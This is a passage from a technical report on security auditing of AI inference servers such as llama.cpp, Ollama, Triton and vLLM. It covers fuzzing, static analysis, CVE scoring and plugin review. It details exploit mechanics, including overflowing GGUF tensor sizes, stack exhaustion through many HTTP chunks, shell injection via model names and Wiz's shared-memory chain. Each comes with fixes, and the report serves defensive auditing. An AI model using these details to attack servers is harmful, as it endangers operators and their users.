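Two of Crucible's harnesses reject any file that declares more than 10,000 tensors or metadata entries. Without this limit, the fuzzer would keep running out of memory on files that are merely very large. But these two harnesses could not have found the 2024 flaws in the tensor and metadata counts, because triggering them took much larger numbers. An auditor who uses such a limit also needs a second harness without it.

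### An overflow worked through

A GGUF file describes a tensor by its dimensions and by a type that determines how many bytes each element takes. The product of the dimensions is the number of elements, and multiplying that by the bytes per element gives the memory required. llama.cpp stores this size in an unsigned 64-bit integer. The largest value it can hold is 2^64 − 1, and adding one to that returns it to zero.

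A tensor with 2^62 elements of four bytes each needs 2^62 × 4 = 2^64 bytes, which wraps to zero in 64-bit arithmetic. The loader accepted this tensor because it checked only that the number of elements was no more than 2^63 − 1, the largest signed 64-bit integer, and didn't check the number of bytes.

llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) describes a file that declared a tensor with slightly more than 2^62 elements. The size calculation overflowed and left a remainder of about 4 megabytes, which llama.cpp used as the size of a tensor that needed more than 18 billion gigabytes. Any later code that relied on the declared dimensions would go past the end of the allocated memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 rather than higher because the victim has to load the file.

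The fix is to check the number of elements before multiplying it by the element size. If each element takes *s* bytes, the loader must reject any tensor with more than (2^64 − 1) ÷ *s* elements, a division that cannot overflow. For four-byte elements, the limit rounds down to 2^62 − 1, so the loader would reject a tensor with 2^62 elements. The advisory also recommends arithmetic functions that report an overflow instead of returning the wrapped result. A later copy of the loader on Hugging Face includes the missing check. It also checks string and array lengths against what remains of the file, and tests for overflow whenever it adds a tensor's size to the running total.

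A fuzzer could easily produce a file like the one in the advisory. The file's huge dimension differs from 1 by a single bit, so flipping that bit in an ordinary tensor is enough. The wrapped size then equals the original tensor's size, so all the offsets in the file still match and no other check fails.

But a harness that only opened the file might miss the flaw, because the loader would reserve its 4 megabytes, fill them and return normally. C permits unsigned numbers to wrap, so the usual sanitizer settings do not report the wraparound. The memory error comes later, when something uses the tensor. To catch the flaw, a harness has to use the tensor's data or check that the dimensions and the size agree.

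### Ollama's lost bug

Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for working attacks, added a category for AI software at its Berlin event in 2025, with Ollama among the targets. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's company, FuzzingLabs, fuzzed Ollama with malformed GGUF files and malformed manifests (the lists of files that make up a model).

About four weeks before the contest, this exposed a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory that it reserved while running. The part of Ollama written in Go accepted metadata fields that were too long. The C++ inference engine then copied the text into a fixed-size space without checking its length. It used strcpy, a C function that copies until it reaches a zero byte, regardless of the space available. The fix for this type of flaw is to check the length at the point of copying, where the size of the destination is known.

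The researchers saw a clear path to remote code execution and had almost finished their attack, but a large refactoring of Ollama removed the flaw two weeks before the contest, so they never entered it.

The finding is good evidence for fuzzing across a language boundary. A harness for the Go code alone would have reported that the file loaded correctly. Testing only the C++ code could have found the overflow, but a developer might have answered that the Go code would never pass such a value. Feeding damaged files to the whole program showed that it did.

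It is weaker evidence that only fuzzing could have found the flaw, because Sonar's static analysis tool also flagged an unsafe strcpy in Ollama's C++ code that year, quite possibly the same flaw. Gerste confirmed that a model file could overflow the buffer but thought the overwritten data was of little use to an attacker.

### Valid fields, unsafe combinations

In *AI Security at Scale*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, Keys says that checking each field separately is not enough, because a loader can accept a file whose fields are all valid but contradict one another. Keys groups the resulting errors into three patterns: two parts of the program use different sizes for the same thing, two lists that should match have different lengths, or an index points outside the list it refers to.

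Quantised models, which store weights in fewer bits to save memory, create many opportunities for such errors. In a common arrangement, the weights are divided into groups, each group has a scale that helps restore the original values, and an index records which group each weight belongs to. An index of 40 is valid if the file has 64 scales, but makes the program read past the end of the list if the file has only 32. Keys traces a public case in GPTQModel, a quantisation tool, from values in the model file to an out-of-bounds read on the GPU.

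A fuzzer that changes one field at a time and checks for a parsing error will therefore miss some of these bugs. The mutator has to vary related fields together, and the harness has to run the code that uses them. Keys also recommends that researchers keep four claims separate: that the source code looks wrong, that a file can get the bad values through the loader, that native code then misuses them, and that an attacker gains something. A crash in an isolated harness may establish only that native code misuses the values.

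That final use often happens in a GPU kernel. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, built a fuzzer for operators, the standard steps from which a model is assembled. Convolution, for example, slides a small window of weights, known as the kernel, across an image. Its parameters have to satisfy this formula:

output size = (input size + 2 × padding − dilation × (kernel size − 1) − 1) ÷ stride + 1

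With an input size of 128, padding of 1, dilation of 1, a kernel size of 5 and a stride of 1, the output size must be 126. Randomly chosen parameters would usually break a rule like this, and the operator would not run.

Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 rules for 13 operators from the documentation. GPU-Fuzz passes these rules to Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of constraints. Without further constraints, Z3 tends to return the same solution at the edge of the permitted range, so GPU-Fuzz picks a parameter at random, excludes its current value and runs Z3 again. It runs each solution in the machine learning frameworks PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle under NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, which detects bad accesses to GPU memory.

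The researchers found 13 previously unknown bugs, seven of them in PyTorch, and developers had confirmed or fixed 12 by publication. Five of the 13 corrupted or misread GPU memory without any error message. The paper concludes that most of the bugs were silent, but its own list does not support this. In one of the others, PyTorch calculated an element count in 64 bits and then truncated it to 32. It used the truncated count to divide the work among GPU threads, some of which wrote outside the output's memory. Keeping the count in 64 bits, or rejecting sizes that do not fit in 32, would prevent this.

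Li and colleagues also compared their tool, GPU-Fuzz, with NNSmith, a fuzzer that generates whole neural networks and mainly checks for wrong results. They ran each tool on PyTorch five times for four hours. GPU-Fuzz recorded an average of 26 memory errors per run and NNSmith recorded none, while NNSmith found an average of 293 inconsistent results and GPU-Fuzz found none. These counts probably include the same flaw many times, since the whole project produced only 13 distinct bugs. They still show that each tool found only the type of error its oracle checks for.

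None of the three frameworks is an inference server, though Triton can run PyTorch models. Whether these bugs matter to a server depends on who chooses the parameters. A model supplier can normally choose them, while an API client usually controls only the input. Coverage is also thin, at 13 operators out of hundreds, and each additional family requires about 100 to 150 lines of new code.

### What it means when a fuzzer finds nothing

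In a 24-hour GGUF fuzzing run with AFL++, Ibrahim and colleagues saw no crash. They also made malformed files by hand from four model families, choosing changes they expected to cause problems for the parser, and none of those files loaded. They warn that their manual changes covered only the cases they had thought of, and that any finite fuzzing run tests only some of the possible files.

The Good–Turing estimate can make the second warning more precise. It gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. In fuzzing, the kinds might be distinct paths through the program. If *n* inputs have been run so far and *f*₁ paths have each been taken by exactly one of them, the chance that the next input takes a new path is roughly *f*₁/*n*.

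Paths that have appeared only once are a guide to how many have not appeared yet. Suppose that after 1 million inputs, 50 paths have appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input reveals a new path is 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in 20,000, so the next 100,000 inputs should reveal about five new paths, and it would be a poor time to stop. If only six paths have appeared exactly once after 12 million inputs, the estimate falls to one in 2 million, and doubling the length of the run would reveal about six more.

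A new path is usually harmless, so the chance of a crash matters more to an auditor. If there have been no crashes, *f*₁ is zero and the formula gives zero, even though a later input might still cause one. A different calculation gives an upper limit. If each input has a chance *p* of causing a crash, the chance of seeing none in *n* inputs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 12 million inputs without a crash, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 4 million.

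Both calculations assume that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed source. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it adapts to earlier results, concentrating on files that recently led to new code coverage. The results are therefore a rough guide to whether another day of fuzzing is worthwhile.

The larger limitation is that these estimates cover only inputs that this fuzzer can make and this harness can deliver. A fuzzer that can't get past the GGUF parser will eventually run out of new paths there. Its *f*₁ will fall towards zero, which makes the work look nearly complete even though almost all the code behind the parser remains untested. An attacker also doesn't choose files at random, and one who has read the source can directly build a file that the fuzzer would produce once in a trillion attempts.

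When coverage stops rising, it often makes sense to change the seeds, the mutator or the harness. *FuzzPilot* (2026) automates part of this for text formats. When AFL++ stops making progress, a language model writes a new mutation recipe, which AFL++ applies many times without calling the model again. The published tests cover only one JSON parser, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on binary model files. The method might be useful sooner for request parsers, since Ventuzelo and Benazzouz crashed Triton with JSON, which the server parsed without a depth limit.

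### Flaws that fuzzing overlooks

A fuzzer reports only the bugs its oracle can detect, and the usual oracle is a crash or a sanitizer alarm. The command injection flaw that Ventuzelo and Benazzouz used to take over Triton produces neither. Triton's Python backend put the model's name into a shell command without cleaning it, so a crafted name could add commands, which ran successfully like any others. An auditor who suspects injection can write an oracle for it by including a harmless command in the name and checking whether it ran. The fix is to start the program directly and pass the name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it.

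Logic flaws are similar. FuzzingLabs found that when a model registry redirected Ollama to another address, Ollama sent the user's login token along with the request. The data was well formed and memory was intact, but Ollama should have dropped the token when the address changed, because the new recipient had no right to it. A test for this flaw needs a rule about who may receive the token, which has to come from the threat model.

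A parser harness calls the parser directly, without a network connection or a user account, so it cannot detect missing authentication that lets a stranger upload a model file. Such a harness could have run on TorchServe's model loader for years without revealing that the management interface was open to the internet. Access also matters for Ollama. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a flaw that exposes server memory to anyone who can reach the model upload interface, so the danger depends on how many people can reach it.

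Fuzzing does not test components that lack a harness, and a project's statement that it "uses fuzzing" does not show which components those are. In an inference server, they are likely to include code that is hard to isolate, such as code that needs several machines, a particular GPU or a long sequence of requests. A harness that opens one file and exits cannot trigger llama.cpp's idle-server flaw, which depends on the timing of two threads.

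GPU memory needs separate checks because AddressSanitizer normally covers only CPU memory. A GPU kernel can overwrite another array while the server continues to answer requests, perhaps with slightly wrong numbers. Compute-sanitizer can detect the bad access, but it doesn't check whether the arithmetic is correct. Li and colleagues suggest running the same operation on a trusted CPU implementation and comparing the results.

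Leaks between users present the same difficulty, since a server can give one customer another's text without crashing. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* applies fuzzing to whole serving systems, but a harness for a file parser has only one user, so it cannot detect these leaks.

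## Static analysis and manual reading of the server's own code

Triton's command injection flaw is visible in a few lines of source code. An auditor who knows that an attacker can choose the model's name can find the flaw just by reading those lines, while a fuzzer looking for crashes would miss it.

### The case for reading the code

Triton, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama are all open source. An auditor can read the code that handles rare errors, unusual GPUs or large clusters as easily as any other part, without a test harness or special hardware. Reading also leads directly to the root cause, whereas a crash gives the auditor only one bad input and the place where the program stopped, from which they must work backwards to the missing check.

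The best argument for manual reading is that a person can judge whether a dangerous line of code is reachable. The line is a vulnerability only if an attacker's data can get to it. To judge this, the auditor has to know which endpoints lead to the function, whether they require an API key, and whom the threat model trusts, none of which a pattern-matching tool takes into account.

A large server has too much code to read line by line in an audit of a few weeks, so auditors use static analysis to choose what to read first.

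### Pattern rules, data tracing and variant analysis

A pattern rule describes a piece of suspicious code, such as any call to strcpy, and a tool lists every match. Semgrep, a widely used tool of this type, parses the code first, so a rule still matches if a programmer has used different spacing or variable names. Such rules are quick to write and run. For example, NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.05* replaced pickle with JSON for messages between processes in Triton's vLLM backend. A very short rule could have listed every use of pickle there, but it could not have shown who was able to send the messages.

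Source-to-sink tracing, also known as taint tracking, is more selective. The auditor names the sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and the sinks, the operations that are dangerous if an attacker controls them. The tool then follows the data through assignments and function calls and raises an alert only if it finds a path from a source to a sink. One of the security company Mondoo's source-to-sink rules raises an alert if untrusted input, such as the body of an HTTP request, can determine how much memory a program requests from the function alloca.

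The alloca function illustrates both static analysis and manual reading well. It reserves memory on the stack, a limited region where each thread keeps the working data of the functions it is running. Allocation is very fast, and the memory is freed when the function that called alloca returns. But alloca doesn't check whether the stack has enough room, so programmers should use it only for small amounts.

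GitHub Security Lab's *SEGV hunt* (2019) was a public exercise in finding unsafe uses of alloca in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. glibc contained hundreds of calls to alloca, many of them safe. Participants wrote queries for CodeQL, a tool that lets auditors search code as if it were a database, and narrowed the list in stages:

1. They found every call to alloca.
2. They dropped calls whose size could never be negative or reach 65,536 bytes.
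3. They dropped calls that ran only after glibc's own test for whether the stack had room.
4. They kept only calls whose size depended on data from a file.

The third stage took the most work because programmers had sometimes stored the test's result in a variable, reversed it with a "not" or wrapped it in another function. A person understands all these forms easily, but the query needed a separate clause for each. For the fourth stage, the query in GitHub Security Lab's model answer includes hand-written descriptions of two library functions, one that measures text and one that reads it from a file, so that CodeQL can follow data through them.

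The third method, variant analysis, uses a known flaw to find others like it. Semgrep's *Finding More Zero Days Through Variant Analysis* recommends starting with the public advisory and the code change that fixed the flaw when auditing open-source software. The auditor uses these to work out what the programmer got wrong, writes a rule to detect that mistake, and runs the rule on the rest of the project or on other projects that may have copied the code. Oligo Security used this method to find ShadowMQ, a set of nearly identical flaws in several inference servers. The method would also have suited the GGUF loader, where developers fixed one overflow in 2025 and left another in the same function.

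### Trail of Bits' audit of Triton

Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* describes in unusual detail how an auditor went from a pattern match to a confirmed flaw. Its author, Will Vandevanter, had just joined the security consultancy, where new staff practise using static analysis tools on an open-source project of their choice. He chose Triton because it was a target at Pwn2Own in 2025.

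Vandevanter ran Semgrep with several public rule sets. One rule flagged calls to alloca in two files, the main HTTP server and the server for Amazon SageMaker. Both files contained the same few lines. When a request arrived, Triton used libevent, the library that handles its network connections, to count the memory segments holding the request. It then used alloca to reserve an array with one 16-byte entry per segment.

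At first Vandevanter thought the problem was theoretical. A typical request occupies one segment, so the array takes 16 bytes. A larger request might occupy more segments, but an attacker could not rely on this, and a reverse proxy would often limit the request's size.

Vandevanter then considered chunked transfer encoding, an HTTP feature that lets a client send a request in pieces, called chunks, without announcing the total length. The HTTP/1.1 standard sets no limit on the number of chunks. A client that sends many tiny chunks can make libevent store the request in many segments, although chunks and segments do not correspond exactly. The client therefore has considerable influence over the size of the array.

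Each of the smallest useful chunks takes 6 bytes to send, including its length and line breaks, and leads Triton to reserve 16 bytes of stack. Vandevanter's test used 523,800 chunks:

- Data sent: 523,800 × 6 = 3,142,800 bytes, or about 3 MB.
- Stack reserved: 523,800 × 16 = 8,380,800 bytes, or about 8.4 MB.

A common stack limit on Linux is 8 MiB (8,388,608 bytes). The array alone would leave less than 8,000 bytes of that for the rest of the thread's work. Triton overflowed its stack and crashed. Vandevanter confirmed in a debugger that the number of segments matched the test.

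To find out who could trigger the crash, Vandevanter traced the flagged lines back to the web addresses that led to them. Some were administrative, such as those for loading models and changing log settings. Others were for listing and running models, which most installations let clients do. Authentication was optional on most of these addresses and off by default, so in a default installation anyone who could connect could crash the server with one request of about 3 MB.

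Vandevanter also tried to turn the crash into remote code execution. A small test program sent different arrangements of chunks, recorded the state of the stack after each crash and restarted Triton. Some arrangements gave partial control over memory, but none led to code execution.

NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07 on 4 August 2025. The new code puts the array on the heap, a much larger pool of memory for data of unpredictable size, and returns an error if the allocation fails. NVIDIA also added tests to catch the same mistake in future. At least one of the flaws had been in Triton for more than five years.

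The repair made large arrays safe to request but did not limit their size. NVIDIA added a limit in release 26.05, which accepts at most 65,536 chunks in a request. At 16 bytes each, an array for that many segments would take 1 MiB. An auditor checking the 2025 fix could reasonably have asked for the limit too, since it also protects against requests that only use up memory.

### A score of 9.8 for a crash

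NVIDIA scored the two flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, at 9.8 each. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23310* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2025-23311* (2025), an attacker can use either flaw to overflow the stack, which might lead to remote code execution, denial of service, information disclosure or data tampering. Vandevanter had demonstrated only denial of service.

The difference changes the CVSS 3.1 score by 2.3 points. An easy network attack that needs no account and no action by a victim contributes about 3.9 points. High damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability adds about 5.9, for a total of 9.8. High damage to availability alone adds about 3.6, for a total of 7.5. The higher score depends on outcomes that nobody had publicly shown for these flaws.

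The scoring standard partly supports both scores. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* says the base score assumes the "reasonable worst case impact" across different installations. This favours 9.8, because stack corruption that an attacker can partly control has led to code execution in many other programs. But the standard's text on impact, reprinted in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*, tells analysts to consider only a final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. An experienced auditor tried to achieve code execution and failed, which favours 7.5.

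MITRE's record for CVE-2025-23311 includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made the day the CVE was published. CISA rated the technical impact "partial" and judged that attackers could not reliably automate the attack. *What is SSVC?*, CERT/CC's guide to this type of assessment, advises analysts to expect a "yes" on automation if a flaw allows remote code execution, so CISA's answers fit a crash better than remote code execution.

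Trail of Bits called remote code execution a realistic outcome of the stack overflow in Triton's HTTP code and cited other researchers' successful attack on Triton. That attack, described in Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, used the Python backend's shared memory. It proves that attackers could take over Triton servers, but it is only weak evidence that the overflow allows remote code execution.

Other Triton scores make 9.8 harder to interpret. Release 25.07 also fixed a flaw that, according to NVIDIA, could let a crafted HTTP request open a reverse shell, which gives the attacker a command line on the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23317* (2025) lists its score as 9.1. A team that fixed flaws strictly in order of score would have dealt with two demonstrated crashes before this flaw. In July 2026 NVIDIA published another stack-based buffer overflow in Triton, but claimed only denial of service.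 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47477* (2026) lists its score as 7.5. The two overflows may differ in ways that justify the gap, but the short public descriptions do not explain it.

In an audit report that kept these claims separate, as Keys recommends, the operator would read that one unauthenticated request stops the server, that the request corrupts memory, and that a serious attempt at code execution failed. These findings are enough to justify updating the server promptly, and they don't suggest that intruders already have a working way to run code on it.

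### What remained in Triton

On 19 September 2025, less than seven weeks after NVIDIA's fix, Tyler Zars and Rob Blakely reported another way to crash Triton without an account. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, published the finding as ZDI-26-061, *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026). According to the advisory, the flaw was in EVBufferToJson. This function converts the contents of a request buffer to JSON.

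Wiz's *CVE-2025-33201* explains that the function did not check the size of the data before processing it. An oversized request caused an exception, the signal that a C++ function sends when it cannot continue. An uncaught exception stops the whole program. NVIDIA corrected the flaw in release 25.10, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-33201* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.5, with damage to availability only. The general remedy is to reject oversized requests before processing them and to catch any remaining exception in the code that handles the request, so that the client gets an error and the server keeps running for everyone else.

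The rule that led Vandevanter to the first two flaws looks for alloca, so it would not have flagged an uncaught exception. A broader variant analysis might have found one. NVIDIA's August fix added code to catch the exception caused by a failed allocation, and an auditor reading that change could have looked for other uncaught exceptions that a client's request might cause in the HTTP code. The Zero Day Initiative's advisory does not describe how Zars and Blakely found theirs.

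MITRE's *CVE-2026-24175* (2026) records an uncaught exception in Triton in April 2026, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-47480* (2026) records another in July.

Triton's handling of nested JSON resembles the alloca flaws even more closely. Many JSON parsers call themselves recursively for each level of nesting, and each call uses more of the stack. A client who sends very deeply nested JSON can therefore exhaust the stack, as Vandevanter did with chunks. In release 26.05, NVIDIA switched to a non-recursive parser for requests that list models. In both cases the client could control how much stack the server used, but the code looks so different that a variant search based only on the first flaw's code pattern will miss the second.

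### Where reading the source falls short

False alarms are the most familiar problem. At ten minutes each, checking 300 calls to alloca would take 50 hours, and most of the calls would be safe. In an example from Semgrep, a memory copy looks unsafe because its size check is in another file. Auditors can narrow a rule to exclude such cases, but the narrower rule may also miss real flaws. Tired or hurried readers also make mistakes. Semgrep's alert about Triton was correct, but Vandevanter at first discounted it.

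More precise tools would not necessarily have done better on Triton. Libevent's segment count depends on how the client divided the request and how libevent stored the pieces, but the count is not itself part of the request's contents. Without a hand-written description of that library function, a source-to-sink tool could easily have treated the count as harmless and dropped the alert. The cruder rule worked because it flagged alloca and left a person to determine whether the client controlled the allocation size.

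A tool also cannot find a mistake for which nobody has written a rule. The person at HN Security whose rule flagged Triton wrote an initial set of 36 rules because Semgrep's standard collections seriously lacked rules for C and C++. CodeQL has a standard query for alloca, but it looks for calls inside a loop, according to GitHub's *Call to alloca in a loop*. The lines that Trail of Bits published from Triton contain a single call and no loop, so the query would probably have missed them.

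Missing security checks are even harder to find, because there is no dangerous call for a rule to match. An auditor can write a rule that lists every web address whose handler never checks the caller's identity, but must first learn how that server is supposed to check it. A check may also exist but be wrong, as in Kubeflow, where the code accepted any user name in a header.

Flaws that depend on timing are hard for both tools and people to find. Each function may be correct when it runs alone, but the error appears only if two threads reach certain lines in an unlucky order. Triton's developers fixed several such flaws in 2026. The notes for release 26.03, *github triton-inference-server/server v2.67.0*, mention one, a race condition that could occur when a client cancelled a request while the server was streaming responses. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release 26.04* fixed a use of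 freed memory during concurrent streaming, and *Triton Inference Server Release 26.07* fixed another in the Python backend, along with a deadlock, in which threads wait for one another forever.

People can find flaws that depend on the order of operations by reading a small area of code closely, as Tokarev and Itach did in llama.cpp. But the number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of steps. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so a reader has to guess which few to check, and then usually needs to run the program to confirm the result.

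The source repository does not contain all the code that a server runs. Some GPU kernels do not exist until the server generates and compiles them for its hardware. A scan of Triton's repository also misses the code that an operator's models and plugins add, so an auditor has to collect that code from the installation to read it.

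## Reviewing plugins, backends and code shipped with models

Extension code is worth reviewing separately, partly because it usually has the same powers as the server. For this reason, vLLM's guide tells operators to treat an endpoint plugin as part of the server's trusted code. Extension code also has many authors and no common reviewer. According to a reply in *Community plugin library*, a thread on vLLM's forum, there is no official collection of endpoint plugins, and authors publish them independently on GitHub or on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

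Extensions can also make the core's checks inadequate, because a value that is harmless in the core may be dangerous in a backend that uses it differently. This happened with model names in Triton's Python backend.

The main argument against reviewing extensions separately is that the review may cover only part of a data flow, as happened in the Kubeflow audit because of its list of repositories. Wiz's attack on Triton combined a mistake in a backend with one in the core, and neither looks very serious alone. A reviewer should therefore start from the extension but follow its data into the core.

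### Kinds of extension code

| Kind | How the server loads it |
|---|---|
| Triton backend | Triton loads a native library from its backend directory or the model's own directory. |
| Triton repository agent or cache | Triton loads a native library from one of two other directories. |
| Custom operator | A plugin or backend registers compiled code with PyTorch, which calls it while the model runs. |
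| vLLM plugin | vLLM calls a function that an installed Python package declares. |
| Model-specific class | vLLM reads the model's configuration file and picks a matching class from its own source code or a plugin. |
| Tool-call parser | The operator names a parser at start-up, and vLLM runs it on the model's output. |
| Chat template | The server normally reads it from the model's files and applies it to each conversation. |
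| Python file in a model repository | Triton's Python backend runs it as the model. vLLM can import it if the model's configuration file names it. |

Triton has separate directories for backends, repository agents and caches. Repository agents are libraries that act when Triton loads or unloads a model, and cache libraries store responses for reuse. NVIDIA warns that an untrusted file in any of these directories can lead to arbitrary code execution, so an audit needs to cover all three.

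vLLM's *Plugin System* lists five groups of plugin. General plugins mostly add support for new models, and platform plugins add support for new hardware. The other three groups process inputs and outputs, record statistics and add web addresses. A platform plugin can include operators written in C++, so a package that looks like ordinary Python may need the same tests for memory errors as a native backend.

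Installing a package can be enough to activate its plugin. According to Embedl's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin*, vLLM scans every installed package at start-up and calls the plugin functions it finds, in every worker process, before it loads the model. It also scans packages that were installed only because another package needed them. Operators can set the VLLM_PLUGINS variable to load only the plugins they name.

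General plugins can also replace parts of vLLM's engine while it runs. *Building Clean, Maintainable vLLM Modifications Using the Plugin System* (vLLM, 2025) recommends this because it spares developers from maintaining their own copy of the server. This makes auditing harder, since a function in vLLM's published source may not be the one the installation runs.

Model-specific classes and tool-call parsers are easy to overlook. Many are in vLLM's own repository, but each serves only one family of models, so most installations never run it and ordinary use is less likely to reveal bugs in it.

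A chat template can come from a client as well as from the model supplier. vLLM's *Security Advisories* include a flaw from October 2025 that let clients exhaust the server's resources by sending a template, or settings for one, in a request. An auditor should check whether the server accepts templates from clients.

### A review checklist

The auditor first needs an inventory of the actual installation: each package that declares a plugin, each library in Triton's three directories and each executable file that came with a model, all with exact versions. These questions then apply to each item:

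1. Who can install or change it? The answer should cover people who can write to the model repository, people who can publish a new version of the package, and clients if the server accepts load commands.
2. What can it do once it runs? The auditor should record its user account and its access to files, credentials and the network. NVIDIA's containers include an account with limited permissions, triton-server, but the operator has to select it.
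3. Which of the core's checks does it repeat, and which does it skip? vLLM's API key protects only certain address prefixes, so a plugin address elsewhere has no authentication unless the plugin adds its own. A plugin that downloads images with its own code could likewise skip vLLM's list of permitted domains.
4. Does it turn text into commands, code, file names or web addresses? NVIDIA advises developers to treat values from a request as untrusted even when the caller has logged in, and to check them against an explicit policy before any such use.
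5. What does it reveal in error messages and logs, and who can read them?
6. What happens if it fails to load? According to vLLM's *Endpoint Plugins*, vLLM logs the error and starts without the plugin. If an operator relied on the plugin to replace a core address with a stricter version, the original address would still be there.

The fourth question is a good place to start because a simple search for shell calls, dynamic imports and Python's eval function quickly finds candidates. The auditor can then use the first question to decide which of them an attacker could reach.

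The checklist works best on code whose flaws are accidental. Someone hiding a harmful function can avoid every suspicious name on the list, so the auditor needs to either read a package from an unknown author in full or strictly isolate it.

### A model name in a shell command

Triton's Python backend runs each model's code in a helper process called a stub. CVE-2025-23316 let an attacker add shell commands through a crafted model name. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting triton-inference-server/server package* (2025) traces the flaw to StubLauncher, the part of the backend that starts the stub. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025), an attacker could supply the name through the interface for loading and unloading models.

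A search for shell calls could have found this flaw, but only if it covered the Python backend's repository, which is separate from the main server's.

Injected commands run with the server's privileges, which let Ventuzelo and Benazzouz use the flaw to run commands as root, the account with full control of a system. Running Triton under the triton-server account would have limited the damage. Sandboxing only the stub program might not have helped, since the shell interprets the name before the stub starts.

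AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists release 25.08 as the fixed version. Developers could start the stub without a shell and also make the core accept only letters, digits and a few safe symbols in model names. Restricting the names would also protect any other backend that passes them to a shell.

The injection's severity depends on what the attacker could already do. As Protect AI's researchers noticed, anyone who can load a complete Python model can run code on the server anyway, so the injection adds little. It matters more if the operator inspects model files before allowing them to load, because the commands are in the name and the files can be clean.

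CISA judged that attackers could automate this attack and that its technical impact was total. It judged Triton's stack overflow less serious, although both have the same CVSS score.

### A private name in an error message

On 15 May 2025, Wiz's researchers reported a chain of flaws in Triton that also involved the stub. The backend's C++ code and the stub exchange data through shared memory, a region that both processes can read and write, to avoid copying large arrays between them. The design depended on outsiders not knowing the region's long random name.

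The chain had three steps:

1. The researchers sent a very large request, and the backend failed to enlarge the region. Its error message, which Triton returned to the client, contained the region's full name.
2. Triton lets clients register shared memory of their own, so that it can read inputs and write outputs there directly. It did not check whether a name belonged to a client's region or an internal one. A client could therefore register the backend's private region and use ordinary inference requests to read and change it.
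3. The region contained control data as well as arrays, including pointers (the addresses of other data) and a queue of messages between the two processes. By changing these, an attacker could make the backend use memory outside the region or act on forged messages.

Wiz's researchers did not publish how they would turn the third step into remote code execution, but Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) supports their account. It credits Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang with finding that a crafted message between processes could make Triton write past the end of a buffer. An attacker could combine this with other flaws to run code as root.

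Scored individually, the flaws in this chain look less serious than they are together. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) gives the name leak, CVE-2025-23320, a score of 7.5. TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool* lists CVE-2025-23319, an out-of-bounds write, at 8.1 and CVE-2025-23334, also an out-of-bounds flaw, at 5.9. None is rated critical, but Wiz's researchers concluded that an attacker without an account could combine them to take over the server. An audit report should therefore rate the chain as well as each flaw.

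Either of the first two mistakes would have been easy to dismiss. Someone reviewing only the backend might have called the error message untidy, because knowing an internal name seems useless, and someone reviewing only the core would have found a documented feature that worked as intended. A reviewer would notice the danger only by asking what a client could do with the name.

NVIDIA fixed the chain in release 25.07 on 4 August 2025, and operators had to update both the server and the Python backend. To prevent similar mistakes, a server should send the client a short error message and write the details to a private log. Its registration code should reject internal regions, and the code that reads messages should check every length and position before using it.

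INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23329* (2025), published in September after the earlier fixes, describes another flaw involving the Python backend's shared memory region. An attacker who identified and accessed the region could corrupt it. NVIDIA fixed this flaw in release 25.08. The public description mentions only denial of service and does not explain how the attacker would find the region.

### What separate processes and sandboxes add

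If extension code runs in its own process, the server can survive a crash in the extension and restart it. The operating system can also give the process its own account, a memory limit, a read-only view of the disk and no network access. An operator or developer has to set these restrictions, because a new process normally starts with the same account and permissions as the one that launched it.

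Wiz's chain shows that a separate process is not a trust boundary by itself. The stub ran in its own process but shared memory with the backend, which trusted the data it read there. Separate user accounts might not have stopped the attack either, because Triton needed access to the shared region for its own work and the attacker could send Triton requests to read and write there. In this role Triton was a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf.

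To make the process a real security boundary, developers would need to treat everything that crosses it as hostile input. Messages should contain plain data instead of pointers, and the receiver should copy a message before checking it so that the sender can't change it afterwards. Clients should not be able to reach the channel. The extra copying takes time, which is a serious objection in a server that uses shared memory to avoid copying large arrays.

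Operators can reduce the risk without redesigning anything by using options NVIDIA documents for restricting groups of Triton's functions to callers who know a secret. These options can cover the shared memory functions as well as model loading. Remote clients have no legitimate use for the shared memory functions, because a client has to be on the same machine as Triton to place data in its shared memory.

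vLLM's plugins have even less separation. General plugins run inside the server's own processes. Endpoint plugins load only in the front-end process, but vLLM gives them an object through which they can call functions in the engine's workers. Keeping an endpoint plugin in the front end therefore does little to contain it.

Even in a strict sandbox, an extension can access the data it needs for its job. A model's Python code can read the prompts it processes and change the answers. Without network access, it cannot send those prompts to an outside server, but it could still store one user's text and include it in another user's reply.

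### One setting and three bypasses

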